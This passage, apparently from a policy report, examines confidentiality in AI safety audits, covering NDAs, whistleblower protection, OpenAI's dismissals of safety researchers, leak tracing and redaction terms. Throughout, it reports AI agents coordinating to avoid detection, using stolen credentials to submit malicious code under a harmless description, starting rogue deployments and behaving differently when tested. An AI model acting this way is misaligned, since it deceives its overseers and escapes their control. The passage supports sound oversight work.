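Regulators can compel disclosure too. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to evaluate the models. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has begun a broad investigation of safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The FTC can also issue binding demands to other organisations, which could include a company's auditors.

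A politician's letter does not legally compel disclosure. In September 2026, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent OpenAI a letter citing reports that the company may have limited METR and Redwood's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Representative Casar's office complained in another letter that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs. If either politician had asked METR for those logs, an NDA that exempted only legally required disclosures would have forbidden METR to hand them over unless a congressional committee subpoenaed them.

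The same wording excludes most whistleblowing, because the law usually permits people to report a danger but doesn't require them to. California, New York and Illinois require reports of "critical safety incidents", but only from developers, and few incidents qualify. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the four categories of incident require actual harm. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

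Arnold and Llerena thought the Hugging Face attack arguably fell outside all four. They wrote in July, when it was unclear whether the agents had hidden their actions. Blumenthal's letter describes agents coordinating to avoid detection, which strengthens the case that they were deceptive. The link to a catastrophe would still be hard to establish, so an auditor cannot assume that the company will have to report what the auditor has found.

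### OpenAI's contracts and an earlier dismissal

OpenAI had already faced criticism in May 2024, when it emerged that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Such a promise, called a non-disparagement agreement, goes further than an NDA because it forbids even criticism based entirely on public facts. Sam Altman apologised, and OpenAI released most former employees from the promise. The company said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

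In June 2024, seven former and four current OpenAI employees signed an open letter, according to Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record*. The letter asked AI companies to drop non-disparagement agreements, let staff raise concerns with the board anonymously, and stop punishing those who warned the public. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. A hotline lets employees report concerns, but it doesn't protect them if they report elsewhere after it fails.

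In April 2024, OpenAI had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, for allegedly leaking. He had sent board members a memo criticising the company's security. In Hindustan Times' *Ex-OpenAI employee on why he was fired*, he says OpenAI then searched his digital records and objected to a safety planning document he had shared. The recipients were three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He said he had first checked the document for sensitive details and that sharing such documents was normal. OpenAI disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

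### The three dismissals of October 2026

According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI dismissed safety employees Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. OpenAI's first statement said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal reported the same day that OpenAI suspected them of giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation.

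The newspaper's later feature, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account. Over the summer, Balesni had campaigned against new model designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni helped write a similar proposal at OpenAI. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

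METR also hired Greenblatt as a contractor for the Hugging Face inquiry, and Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's internal chat system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app. People at OpenAI already disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property from outside groups, while Korbak says he warned that METR would get too little access.

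On 1 September, the news site The Information described a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that reportedly made the model more powerful and its reasoning less visible. OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later, OpenAI called the researchers into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

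The researchers give different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

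Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had once needed that access for recruiting and says she asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September, she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, by her account, reported it immediately. OpenAI later said it had no problem with the access itself. If her account is complete, OpenAI punished the kind of prompt reporting that a good policy would encourage.

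On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied being The Information's source and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI replied the next day that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It also denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, in a statement printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

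METR has said very little, though both it and Redwood told the Journal that they take confidentiality seriously. METR has since hired Greenblatt, which suggests that it trusts him. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information and says he never shares such information with reporters.

OpenAI has not publicly accused the researchers of giving secrets to METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. That link comes from Korbak's account and from unnamed sources. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rule they broke. The researchers cannot prove that OpenAI's stated reason is a pretext, although all three had recently spoken out about safety.

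The disappearing messages are weak evidence of leaking. Korbak calls using them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. If 90% of leakers and 60% of innocent safety researchers used them, finding them would multiply the odds that someone leaked by only 1.5. Automatic deletion also removes messages that could have cleared an innocent person. OpenAI says that it had not approved Signal for this purpose, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

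SB 53 would probably not protect a disclosure to METR or Greenblatt, since neither is on its list of recipients. It might protect Balesni's discussions with a senior executive, if he had reasonable cause to believe that the new designs posed a specific and substantial danger. He would also have to show that those discussions contributed to his dismissal. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but METR signed its new agreement with OpenAI six weeks later.

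### How tracing exposes a whistleblower

A per-recipient mark identifies whose copy reached an outsider but not why, so it can expose a whistleblower who hands over documents as evidence. Suppose an auditor gives a regulator a marked page showing that a company released a model despite an unresolved safety objection. If the regulator quotes the page in a letter to the company, the company can identify the auditor from the mark. The auditor could avoid this risk by describing the page from memory, but a regulator may find that less convincing. Hagen's history of the NSA leaks suggests that officials and the public may ignore a warning until somebody produces documents.

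Least privilege has a similar effect. In the earlier example of 12 auditors, an anonymous complaint from an auditor about an unrepaired safeguard flaw would probably have come from one of the three security specialists. Regulators can reduce the risk of exposing the author by asking the company for a broad set of records, so that the request does not single out one file.

A company can also use real violations as a pretext for punishing critics. Suppose 20% of its staff have broken some confidentiality rule in the past year, mostly in trivial ways. If it searches the records of ten critics, the chance that it finds at least one violation is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The company would have found the violation only because it chose to search critics. Comparing the critic's punishment with the punishment for similar violations by other employees would help expose the pretext.

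AI companies nevertheless have good reasons to trace leaks. OpenAI says it cannot do its work without a high degree of trust, and a company that can't identify a leaker may cut off everyone's access. Tracing can also clear innocent people. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic now tells its employees to share information with METR but excludes some categories, such as model architectures, because of the high risk of leaks. It might exclude less if it could trace leaks better.

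Critics reply that the fear of being traced also stops conversations that an audit depends on. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, argues that OpenAI will have to show through its actions that talking to outside groups does not harm a career, since it would claim to support openness whether or not it did. He accepts that OpenAI may have had good reasons, which it cannot publish, for the dismissals. Nobody has measured how many warnings the dismissals have prevented, and people who stay silent are hard to count.

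### Letting the right people trace leaks

Before an audit begins, a company and its auditors can agree in their contract which regulators an auditor may contact without the company's permission, including about dangers that break no law. SB 53 already names a regulator for employees to contact, and the European Commission's AI Office has had an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. Using contracts to extend this arrangement to outside auditors in the United States is a proposal, and the chosen regulator would have to agree to receive hazardous material and be able to store it securely.

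Employees also need to know what they may tell auditors. The three researchers asked OpenAI in their letter to set this out clearly. Anthropic already does part of this with its list of excluded categories. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo instead restricts what Apollo can publish. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo cannot use what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. This gives an employee's warning some weight without making the employee a public source, though OpenAI may still be able to guess who spoke.

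Someone independent of the company could hold the tracing key, the table that links marks to names. For AI audits, this too is only a proposal. The independent party would have to make the marked copies itself, because the company could secretly keep the key if it made them. To avoid relying on one person's honesty, the independent party could encrypt the table and divide the password among three holders, such as the company, a representative of the auditors and a retired judge.

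In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a password among three holders so that any two can recover it. A computer treats the password as a number s, chooses another number a at random, and computes f(x) = s + ax, using arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number. The holders receive f(1), f(2) and f(3), one each. Any two of them can use the difference between their values to find a, and then calculate s. A holder with only one value learns nothing about s, because for every possible s there is exactly one a that fits. The company therefore could not open the table alone, and one uncooperative holder could not block an investigation if the other two agreed.

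The agreement would also need to state when the key may be opened. The company might have to identify the leaked passage, show that it had reached someone with no right to it and explain the harm. If the text had gone only to a permitted regulator, the holders would refuse. If it had appeared in a newspaper, they could first ask the regulator in confidence whether somebody had reported the same danger and received no answer. If they opened the key, they would give investigators only the matching name, record the request and later tell the person named.

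Controlling the marks does not protect a whistleblower if the company can identify them another way. In the OpenAI case, the reported evidence came from phones and messages, so the restrictions would also have to cover access logs and device searches. Banking has a precedent for limiting any attempt to identify a whistleblower. In 2018, British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter about a colleague. He had asked the bank's security team to find the author, and he was fined even though the team failed.

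The EU directive also protects a person who publicly discloses a breach if a public authority has not taken appropriate action on their report within three months, or six in justified cases. The person need not wait if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. The 2024 open letter asked AI companies to grant a similar right when other channels had failed, but American law gives outside auditors no general right to go public.

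Three months is too long if a company plans to release a dangerous model next week, so an audit agreement could set shorter deadlines for each kind of danger. OpenAI's one-day repair of the ChatGPT Agent flaws suggests that a week is enough to acknowledge a serious flaw and describe a plan, even if the repair itself takes longer. An auditor who received no adequate answer could go to the named regulator. If the regulator also failed to act, the auditor could tell the public what kind of danger remained unresolved, without publishing the steps of an attack.

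## What confidentiality costs auditors and the public

Confidentiality can make an audit less accurate, because auditors who see only part of the evidence may draw wrong conclusions. It can also make the published report less useful, because readers cannot check a finding if the company has removed the evidence for it.

### How more access changes the findings

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack became more accurate as OpenAI supplied more data. On their first two visits, in late July and early August 2026, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search tends to miss agents that had used the same message board for other purposes. The researchers pointed out the gap, and on the third visit OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

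The third visit let the researchers correct at least one misreading. The word "PHASEONE" appeared often in the agents' messages, and they had taken it for a stage of a joint project, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work. They could not repeat all their earlier experiments on the larger set, so parts of the published account are still based on the smaller one.

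Because they had two separate records of the same events, they could also check whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages from the board at random, looked for the action that had produced each one, and estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. An auditor who receives only one set of files, chosen by the company, cannot check completeness this way.

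There is also some experimental evidence. In March 2025, Anthropic published the hidden-objective experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite, in which four teams examined a model that its developers had trained to pursue a secret goal. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which had only ordinary access to the model, did not. The experiment involved only one model and four teams, however. If access had made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would still have been a 1 in 4 chance that it was the team with less access. A planted goal may also be easier or harder to find than one that develops by accident.

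Limited access can force auditors to rely on the model they are testing. When Apollo tested OpenAI's o1, it could not see the model's chain of thought, so it asked the model to summarise its own reasoning. A model that was hiding something could leave it out of its summary, and OpenAI warned in o1's system card that the summaries might not be faithful.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that this problem is getting worse because of "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to tell a test from real use and behave differently. A deceptive model with this ability could appear safe in every test. Apollo concludes that evaluators need access to a model's internal workings as well as its answers ("white-box" access).

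METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that wide and deep access let METR put a limit on the risk in its Frontier Risk Report without the caveats that its earlier projects had needed. This is METR's own judgment, and nobody assessed the same companies with less access for comparison.

### What METR agreed to for its Frontier Risk Report

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which non-public facts about itself METR could disclose. In May, METR published a report on all four companies, concluding that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to stop.

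The companies had no right to approve the public report, although some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, as notice, and made minor edits in response to their comments. A company that can veto only individual facts can weaken the public case for a report's conclusion, but it can't suppress the conclusion as it could by vetoing the whole report.

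METR has openly acknowledged weaknesses in these terms. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave the project without public notice. Suppose ten companies join such a project, four have a serious problem, and two of those four leave. The report would then show the problem at two of eight companies, or 25%, when the true figure for the original ten was 40%. METR named four participants, but readers cannot tell from the list whether a fifth company joined and withdrew.

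METR also marked a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says the companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not mark where.

METR says that its work depends on good relationships with the companies and that this influenced its choices. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it was slow to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

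Leaving out weak and minor claims is ordinary editing. Avoiding comparisons between companies harms the public more, because a regulator with few inspectors would want to know which company to visit first. METR's need for good relationships with the companies gives it a reason to leave out unflattering claims but not flattering ones, so any errors probably favour the companies. METR stands by its conclusions and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for disclosure.

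### What OpenAI removed from the Hugging Face report

For the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI agreed in advance that Wijk and colleagues could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' raw chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, and the researchers paraphrased others. They put these paraphrases in curly brackets and used angle brackets where they were unsure what the original meant.

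A paraphrase of an agent's reasoning is a poor substitute for the original text for judging what the agent intended. The reasoning is terse and often ambiguous, so readers need the exact words to dispute the researchers' interpretation.

OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model. It removed the count of how many times the agents' computing environments had reset, and the method for counting the resets. A graph still shows when the resets happened, but the researchers warn that they may have rounded the counts in a way they deliberately don't describe. OpenAI also had them replace part of one agent's name with "[big]".

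The missing numbers probably matter little to most readers, but the missing training history may matter more because it could help outsiders judge whether other models are likely to behave the same way. But the agreed scope already excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, as well as the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs and similar behaviour outside the chosen dates. A statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions therefore covers only the questions the researchers could investigate.

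OpenAI's comments also led the researchers to change the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. A redaction statement does not cover such changes, though moving a finding from the first page to a footnote can hide it almost as well as deleting it. The researchers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they worried their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They also acknowledge that this worry affected their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their findings and praised OpenAI for answering questions openly during its own investigation.

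### Apollo's terms

Apollo plans two public reports from its four months at OpenAI, one on whether training rewarded subversion and the other on testing, internal use and detection. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, each will include the methods, conclusions, limitations and any questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable." Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

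Suppose Apollo finds that a reward used in training taught a model to hide its mistakes. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the description of the reward as a trade secret, but not to drop the finding just because it was embarrassing. Apollo could add that the removed passage contained its main evidence, so readers would know how much they had to take on trust.

| Assessment | What the company may remove | What the evaluator may tell readers about it |
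|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Any non-public fact about itself | Whether the removals matter to the conclusions |
| Hugging Face report | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Whether OpenAI removed anything important that the text does not describe |
| METR and Redwood's monitoring pilot | Sensitive information | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
| Apollo's pilot | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | How the removals affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

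Apollo's terms look the best of the four for readers, although Apollo has not yet published anything under them. The ban on removing unfavourable findings will be hard to enforce, because an embarrassing passage about training will often also contain a trade secret, and OpenAI can truthfully give that as its reason for removing the passage. An independent mediator, like the one Brundage and colleagues propose for disputes about access, could decide whether a redaction removes more than is needed to protect the secret.

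Press accounts of these terms differ. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reported that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but did not mention OpenAI's promise about unfavourable material. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives the same grounds and adds that OpenAI agreed not to conceal data merely because it could make the company look bad. The promise therefore seems to apply both to what Apollo sees and to what it publishes. The three grounds are still broad, and Mother Jones has reason to complain that OpenAI has the final say on much of what Apollo can investigate.

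### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. In October, Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that as recently as 5 October both companies had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. It cited two unnamed people with knowledge of the talks, one of whom said that Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October.

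Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

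These replies and the sources' account could both be largely true. A company can give up its right to approve a report and still decide which facts in it are confidential. Reuters saw a contract under which evaluators could not publish confidential information without the company's consent. Under such a term, what evaluators can publish depends heavily on how "confidential" is defined. OpenAI's published contract excerpts define it broadly enough to cover an assessor's own work product.

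Companies have a real problem, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, Anthropic cut material from METR's study of Anthropic's research speed. A report could give the rate of improvement without the method behind it, but readers would then find it harder to judge whether the rate will last.

Anthropic's stricter rule for new evaluators is understandable, since they may not recognise a trade secret. But new evaluators may also find it hardest to resist the company's edits, and the public has no record from which to judge whether they resisted.

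More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter setting out evaluators' minimum conditions: independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Protection matters because, as Rumman Chowdhury told Reuters, companies control the access that evaluators depend on, which gives companies influence over what evaluators report even if no contract mentions it.

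The companies also have more at stake in each report than they did a year ago. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. A company facing such a lawsuit has legal as well as commercial reasons to care how an evaluator words its findings.

Critics of OpenAI's November agreements are as concerned about what evaluators can see as about what they can publish. Sydney Von Arx told NPR that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. An employee may decide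 not to point out such a gap if OpenAI will know about the conversation in advance.

OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees it has not yet approved. OpenAI also has a reasonable case for restricting access to Slack, which contains much that no evaluator needs, including employees' private remarks. It could let evaluators run supervised searches of the channels relevant to their task, which would be closer to least privilege than either full access or none.

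Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and the four groups are credible. He also considers them a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-level access. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying, but OpenAI acknowledged that the assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October.

### What a redaction statement tells readers

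In a redaction statement, an evaluator says whether the company removed anything important. Readers cannot check the statement without seeing the missing text, so its value depends on how willing the evaluator is to say that the company removed something important.

Suppose companies remove something important from 30% of reports, and evaluators issue a clean statement whenever nothing important is missing. If evaluators also report 80% of the important removals, a clean statement lowers the probability of an important omission from 30% to about 8%. If they report only 30% of those removals, because they fear losing access or set a high bar for complaints, the probability falls only to 23%. These figures are illustrative, and nobody outside the companies and their evaluators has the information to estimate the real ones.

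In a more detailed statement, an evaluator could mark each place where the company removed text, say roughly how much is missing, give the company's reason and name the conclusions that depend on the missing text. Readers could then see, for example, that a finding about biological weapons is fully documented while one about training rests on two missing pages. They could also compare reports over time. A company that used to remove one page in 50 and now removes one in five ought to explain why.

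If every evaluator published such a statement, readers would also know to be wary of a report without one.

### A second reader

Another remedy is to show the full text to someone else who can judge the redactions. Apollo Research argues more generally that an independent third party can examine sensitive material and report only its conclusion, which supports the developer's claims without revealing any secrets. Apollo does such assessments, so it would benefit if they became common.

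With a second reader, the public would know that two people, not just one, thought the redactions were harmless. In the example where evaluators report only 30% of important removals, suppose the second reader catches half of the ones the first did not report. The chance that a report with two clean statements is missing something important then falls from 23% to 13%. It falls by less if the second reader also depends on the company for future work and so has the same reasons to stay quiet. The second reader is also one more person who could leak the whole report.

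Anthropic already uses outside reviewers for some of its reports. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and, separately, a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. But an outside reviewer can assess only what is in the report, and the February report had a serious omission.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that the filters meant to stop its models helping with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where people test and rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging of suspicious exchanges. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. It admitted that it had not considered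 these platforms as a source of risk in the February report, and changed its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

Even the redacted parts of the February report contained nothing about the platforms, but an auditor who could examine Anthropic's systems might have found the gap. Anthropic said it disclosed the problem partly so that other developers would look for the same one, which they could not have done if it had stayed confidential.

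### Delayed release

A company can also promise to publish the missing passages later. This works for a test score or a safeguard flaw that the company will soon repair, but not for a dangerous biological procedure. Delay can also mean that people learn of a danger only after a model's release, too late to object to releasing it.

Findings can also go out of date, as they did in METR and Redwood's monitoring pilot. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system during the exercise, so the public summary that appeared in October described a version that had already changed.

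A promise to release redacted passages later means little unless outsiders can check that nobody has changed the text in the meantime. The auditor can make this possible by publishing a hash of each passage with the redacted report. When the company releases a passage, anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the published one. Because each passage has its own hash, readers can check the released ones even if others must stay secret forever.

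A competitor could work out a missing test score from its hash by hashing every possible value and seeing which matches, because a score between 0 and 100, given to one decimal place, has only 1,001 possible values. The auditor can prevent this by adding a long random number to each passage before hashing it, and publishing the number when the passage is released. The hash would prove that the text had not changed, but it would not prove that the text was accurate or force the company to release it on time. The agreement could let the auditor publish on the due date unless a mediator extends the delay.

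### Using an AI model to judge redactions

Anthropic tried another method for its August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web, it gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and source code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The model produced its review in 24 minutes. It began by noting a conflict of interest, since a Claude model was assessing a report about Claude models, and described the draft as candid and largely faithful.

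The review also made three criticisms, which Anthropic published. One section was more reassuring than the full record justified. A system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that the review rated among the most informative about the model's alignment (how far its behaviour matches its developers' intentions). The review suggested that Anthropic could have published a version without the sensitive details.

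Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail had there been more time, but it still left the incident out of the published report. Readers know that Anthropic omitted something potentially important, which they might not have learned from a general redaction statement. They still can't judge whether the incident was as informative as the review claimed, or whether Anthropic had a good reason to remove it.

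This method adds very little risk of a leak, because the files stay inside Anthropic and no new person reads them. It is also quick enough to repeat for every report. But Anthropic built the model, wrote its instructions and chose which records it could search. Outsiders can't confirm that the published review was the first one the model produced, or that the company would have published a harsher one. An outside auditor could write the instructions, run the model on the company's servers and agree beforehand to publish the first result.

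Some evidence also suggests that AI models may judge other models too kindly. In the Hugging Face inquiry, Wijk and colleagues found that the AI agents helping them often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts they were analysing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not clearly state that this was deceptive. The Claude review may not have had the same fault, since the inquiry used an OpenAI model for a different task and the Claude review did criticise Anthropic's draft.

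Someone outside Anthropic could read about the missing incident and check whether a safe summary is possible. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some oversight of the company, can now demand an external audit of these reports but has not yet done so.
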